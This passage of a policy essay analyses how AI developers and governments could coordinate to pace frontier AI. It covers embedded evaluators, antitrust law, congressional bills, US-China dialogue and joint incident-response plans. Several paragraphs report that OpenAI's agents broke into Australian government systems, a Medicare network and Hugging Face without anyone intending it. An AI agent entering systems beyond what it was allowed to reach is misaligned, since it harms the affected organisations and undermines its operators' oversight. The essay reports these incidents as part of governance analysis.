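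The payoffs in the example apply only if each developer's restraint helps a little. If one published model can undo the others' efforts, four signatories would each lose 3 for nothing, so no threshold below five is worth having and a single holdout could again block the agreement. A lower threshold is therefore more useful against accidents during testing, which add up across developers, than against the release of dangerous weights. The signatories could limit their losses by agreeing to drop the restriction if an outsider caught up with them, but the outsider could then end the agreement by speeding up. Anthropic's condition for pausing has the same weakness.

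### Evaluators inside the company

Signing an agreement also means little if nobody can see what the developer does afterward. The main proposal for this problem is embedded evaluators, who would address differences in how much developers disclose and in how well they control their own models.

According to Vonk's *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026), Amodei's plan gives an outside team such as METR a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company. The evaluators then compare the company's actions with its promises, report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. They examine the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

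An evaluator with this access can learn much more than one who only tests a model before release. Such an evaluator could have seen OpenAI restart its evaluations in July, or could confirm that Anthropic put off its training run. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's evaluators had begun work by late November, and OpenAI had announced some form of similar access.

Faster detection would make an agreement easier to keep. In the cartel model, if five equal members take three months to discover a breach, their agreement holds only if they expect the contest to last at least 15 months. If evaluators notice a forbidden training run within two weeks, the members need to expect a contest of only ten weeks.

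Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Banks have put up with this for decades without losing their secrets to competitors, which is encouraging. But bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Supervisors also miss problems, as in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London even though dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank.

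The independence of outside evaluators is another worry. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Anthropic's money and personal connections extend throughout AI safety, so outside evaluators would be the company's associates. It offers little evidence that these ties have changed any evaluator's findings, and METR has published uncomfortable findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, evaluators can't reassure a rival that distrusts them. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is breaking a joint limit. A clean report lowers this to about 5% if the rival believes the evaluators would catch 80% of breaches, but only to about 15% if it believes they would catch 30%. Letting competitors help choose the evaluators might build more trust than giving the same evaluators more access.

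Every party to an agreement would have to admit auditors. Auditors at Anthropic can report on that company, but they learn nothing about a training run at xAI or DeepSeek. On 16 September a group of advocacy organisations including FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they ask for independent, compulsory audits.

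### Permission to cooperate

Some developers want to coordinate but fear that their own lawyers or another party's will object. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how serious this problem is under American antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without considering any benefits. A joint pause in training or release could look like a restriction of output.

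Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers then pause comparable work while someone investigates, and they all resume once they meet certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pauses.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
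|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable, because a court may see a restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, who tells them when to pause | Some, though there is a better case for the rule of reason |
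| Pausing requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

The legally safest voluntary version also gives rivals the least assurance. Even OpenAI's old promise, to stop competing with a careful project and start helping it, could raise a legal problem. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but would probably need an agreement with the competitor to help it.

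Felstead's main proposal for pauses is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. This law puts joint research under the rule of reason and lets participants limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review.

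To help developers share warnings, Felstead proposes a law modeled on a 2015 one that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful, for example where the partners together had no more than 20% of the market. Leading AI developers would be well above that, so new guidelines would need a separate category for them. A developer can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. Such guidance is quicker than legislation but weaker, because private companies can still sue and a new administration can reverse it.

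Felstead doubts that most safety cooperation is illegal. Joint testing and incident reports would probably be legal under the rule of reason. Legal uncertainty is therefore a reasonable excuse for not signing a joint pause, but a poor one for not sharing test results. Legal permission also helps only developers that already want to cooperate. It gives Meta no reason to join, and an American exemption does not bind European competition authorities. Congress would also have to watch for developers using safety talks to discuss prices or release dates.

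### A law that binds the unwilling

Legislation addresses the differences in belief and motive that voluntary schemes leave alone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports Amodei's reason for wanting it, which is that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. The five principles in his second essay on pacing would work as follows:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security. They would disclose serious incidents publicly, but could give the most sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators.
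- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also try to break the protections around the model's weights.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A qualified agency could extend the 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, and safety work would be exempt.
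- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds beyond which a model needed matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no figures.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. While AI helps to build better AI, each generation can arrive sooner than the last. A fixed wait guarantees people some time to study a model before it influences the next. It would also treat cautious and hasty developers alike, which matters because Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress a day before Amodei asked for the limit (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

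Someone would have to define "much more capable", and developers would adapt to the definition. If the wait applied to any model at least 5 points better than the last on Epoch's index, a developer could train a series of models, each 4 points better than the last, and never wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, if the test was hard to manipulate.

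By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main requirement | Limits on pace |
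|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff embedded in the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or outside use | The regulator could limit the growth of capabilities or what goes into training |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | None reported |

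The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan and in places goes beyond it. The regulator could require a given level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though it was still a discussion draft.

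Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the best models kept improving at the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured, they would gain another 21 points in that time. In May, only about 13 points separated first-place OpenAI from ninth-place DeepSeek. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which would cover an obvious danger but not a gradual one.

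The MONITOR Act is far from certain to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no bill in an earlier AI package had reached the House floor. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". But his administration has moved some way towards supervision. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach to approving models into law.

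The auditor deadline covers developers that have not volunteered for embedded evaluators, so it is useful even if the audits are modest. But it appears to depend on the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, so a company that missed the deadline might face no penalty beyond the White House's disapproval. Companies that hire their own auditors can also hire lenient ones. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved the company's accounts until shortly before it collapsed in 2001.

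### Who pays, and who watches the regulator?

The strength of Sacks's objection about fixed costs depends partly on which companies a law covers. The June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed applied its main duties to companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), this would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A start-up with a few customised models would be exempt.

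A revenue threshold also has problems. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would have to start spending about a tenth of its revenue on compliance. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would reduce this burden by scaling its audits to a company's revenue and resources. A developer that earns little because it gives its models away is a harder case. It could publish a dangerous model while staying below the threshold, so a law would also need a test of capability.

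Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator becomes a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker, because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never how to align the officials who could switch it off. The June block on Anthropic's models supports his argument, since the government published no standard that the company had failed to meet. Amodei's plan does require a defined administrative process before the government blocks a model. Published thresholds and a right of appeal to a court would make that power harder to abuse, though they would also slow its use.

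The companies' help with drafting legislation also needs scrutiny. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft that Anthropic circulated in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might have made it even harder to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger, but lawmakers who had relied on Anthropic's good faith in October would have started from the weaker text.

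Critics on the other side think even the November version is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Under a ban, regulators would not have to decide what pace of development is too fast, but they would still have to decide when a model had become superintelligent, so they would need much the same tests and access.

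### Agreement between governments

No American law can stop a developer in Beijing from publishing its weights. An agreement between the United States and China could in principle cover most of the remaining developers, and it would depend on the decisions of two governments instead of those of many developers.

The two governments made a small start in September 2026. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters.

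An incident channel wouldn't restrict developers in either country, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government systems without anyone at the company intending it. If they had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack. A quick message explaining what had happened would help, as long as the company had noticed the intrusion and told its own government. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach.

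Chips are the most obvious means of enforcing limits on development, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American designs. Amodei wants the US government to seek an agreement while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to confirm where exported chips are.

These aims conflict to some extent. If the United States keeps its controls whatever China does, it may preserve its own lead, but it gives China no reason to accept a limit. To use chips as leverage, the United States would have to offer more of them in return for compliance and be ready to stop supplying them if China didn't comply. It could sell them in instalments to data centres that inspectors can visit. If China broke the agreement, it would keep the chips already delivered but lose access to the next generation,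 so the United States could renew the threat every year or two.

Leverage also requires control over where the chips go. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known about it. Based on IFP's estimates, losing all its rented and smuggled chips would set China back by less than three months. Threatening to cut off those chips therefore gives some leverage, but fairly little, and it will shrink as China makes more chips of its own.

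### When prevention fails anyway

All these remedies aim to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have neglected planning for a joint response once one has begun. This is again a collective action problem, because the company that prepares pays for it while everyone shares the benefit.

Mengesha borrows remedies from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of critical infrastructure. Organisations would commit in advance to certain responses, follow shared procedures and have a permanent forum for coordination. They would also share their "if-then" plans with each other, including how they decide that a warning sign calls for action.

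The paper appeared on 15 July. The next day, Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI took four more days to link it to its own agents. If the developers had already agreed to search their agents' logs within 24 hours whenever a major AI platform reported an unexplained attack, OpenAI might have identified its agents by 17 July. With a list of emergency contacts, it might also have avoided reporting the Medicare breach to a publicly listed email address.

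Such plans would work with as few as two participants and improve as more join. They require little agreement about how dangerous AI is, since even a company that thinks disaster unlikely wants to know whose agents are in its network. But a plan does not guarantee a response. OpenAI had a 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts in September and still took more than two hours to stop a training run. Developers would have to practise together. A detailed plan could also show attackers or rivals where a company is weak.

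### How much each remedy asks for

The table compares the remedies by how many developers they need and how far they depend on those developers meaning what they say.

| Remedy | Who has to take part | Good faith it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | Enough developers to reach the threshold, or all of them if one release can spoil the result | A good deal, unless someone checks |
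| Embedded evaluators | Every developer in the agreement | Some, because a company can hide things or end the access |
| Antitrust permission | At least two willing developers | A great deal, since it only allows cooperation |
| National law | A legislature, but no willing developers | Little from developers, more from the regulator |
| Agreement between states | Two or more governments that can bind their developers | Little if inspections work, a great deal if they don't |
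| Shared response plans | At least two developers | Little |

A national law would depend least on developers' cooperation, and it would strengthen most of the other remedies. It would remove the antitrust risk from any pause it required and stop companies from dismissing their embedded evaluators. It would also give Washington a limit to offer Beijing credibly, since a government can't promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't control. Its main drawback is delay, but developers that already want embedded evaluators and response plans could adopt them at once, which would provide some protection while Congress decided.

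That would still leave Mistral, which neither an American law nor a treaty with China could bind. The European Union would have to join, making three parties. If each party independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, all three governments would keep theirs 73% of the time, compared with 39% for nine separate developers. But the 73% figure holds only if each government can stop its own developers from publishing a dangerous model, and by December 2026 none of the three had shown that it could.
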